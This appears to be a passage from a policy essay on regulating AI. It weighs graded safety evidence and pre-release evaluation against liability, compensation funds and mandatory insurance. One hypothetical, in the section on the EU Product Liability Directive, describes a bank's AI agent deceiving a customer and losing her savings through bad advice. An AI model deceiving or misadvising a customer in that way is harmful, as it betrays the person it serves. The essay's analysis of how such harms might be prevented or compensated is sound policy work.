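Most industry proposals fall under this policy. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants outside evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops so they can observe a developer's safety practices from the inside. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this.

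Some supporters take aviation as their model. Nick Reese, a former US official interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, suggested measuring success in AI as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. Graded evidence also lets a regulator match requirements to the stakes. A program that sorts letters could need only a few tests, while an agent that moves money could need proofs about its payments, outside evaluators and a plan for refunds.

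The policy assumes that a guarantee is unavailable for most general systems at present, and that weaker evidence can distinguish acceptable systems from dangerous ones. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, rejects the second assumption for the most capable models. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Commercial pressure would then decide the doubtful cases, and companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval.

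He also objects that a review before release comes too late for some risks, because thieves could steal a dangerous method from a company that never released the model. He compares waiting for a safety case to fail with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. OpenAI's rules for training runs partly answer this objection because they apply before a model is finished, but judging a confusing case under pressure remains a problem.

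Chesterman (2023) also points out that regulations for general AI face many "unknown unknowns". Monitoring helps with these only if the first failures are small enough to learn from. Graded evidence is therefore a convincing policy for a bank's agent with limited access, but a much weaker one for a system whose first serious failure could be too severe to leave any chance to learn from it.

### Rely on liability and insurance

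Legislators could instead let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm it causes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI liability in Europe* distinguishes several rules. Under fault liability, a victim has to show that somebody was at fault, for example that the bank failed to monitor its agent. Under product liability, the producer pays for harm from a defective product, even if the producer was not careless. Strict liability also requires no fault, and in its strongest form the victim has to show little more than that the defendant caused the harm.

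Liability does not require a regulator to predict anything. Developers know more about their systems than officials do, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Liability also fits Brennan's undecidability argument, because a court judges what has already happened. Yet Brennan doubts that liability will be enough, and AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

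The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A court can presume a defect if one seems likely and the case is so complex that the victim would find it excessively hard to prove. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a customer who lost her savings through an agent's bad advice. If an agent deceived her but she lost nothing, she would have even less to claim.

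Disputes about cause are another obstacle, since the fault may lie with the developer, the bank, the data or the customer. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) reports doubts that the traditional rules of negligence and strict liability suit autonomous systems, and proposes a compensation fund. A fund can pay victims without a long argument about blame. But if every developer paid the same contribution, the fund would not reward developers for being careful.

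The most serious objection to relying on lawsuits is that they give companies too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. A company worth £10 million can lose at most £10 million, even if its system causes £10 billion of damage. In 2024 Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI causes a small harm that might easily have been a catastrophe, and that the law require developers to carry insurance. His proposal would still miss incidents that apparently harm nobody, such as those in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

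Insurance also brings back the problem that liability was supposed to avoid, because an insurer has to estimate how often the system will fail and how much each failure will cost before it can set a premium. For a reminder program, it could use the proof, the trial and the pharmacist's records. For a general agent, it would need the same tests, audits and safety cases as a regulator, and it could refuse to insure the agent if they were unconvincing.
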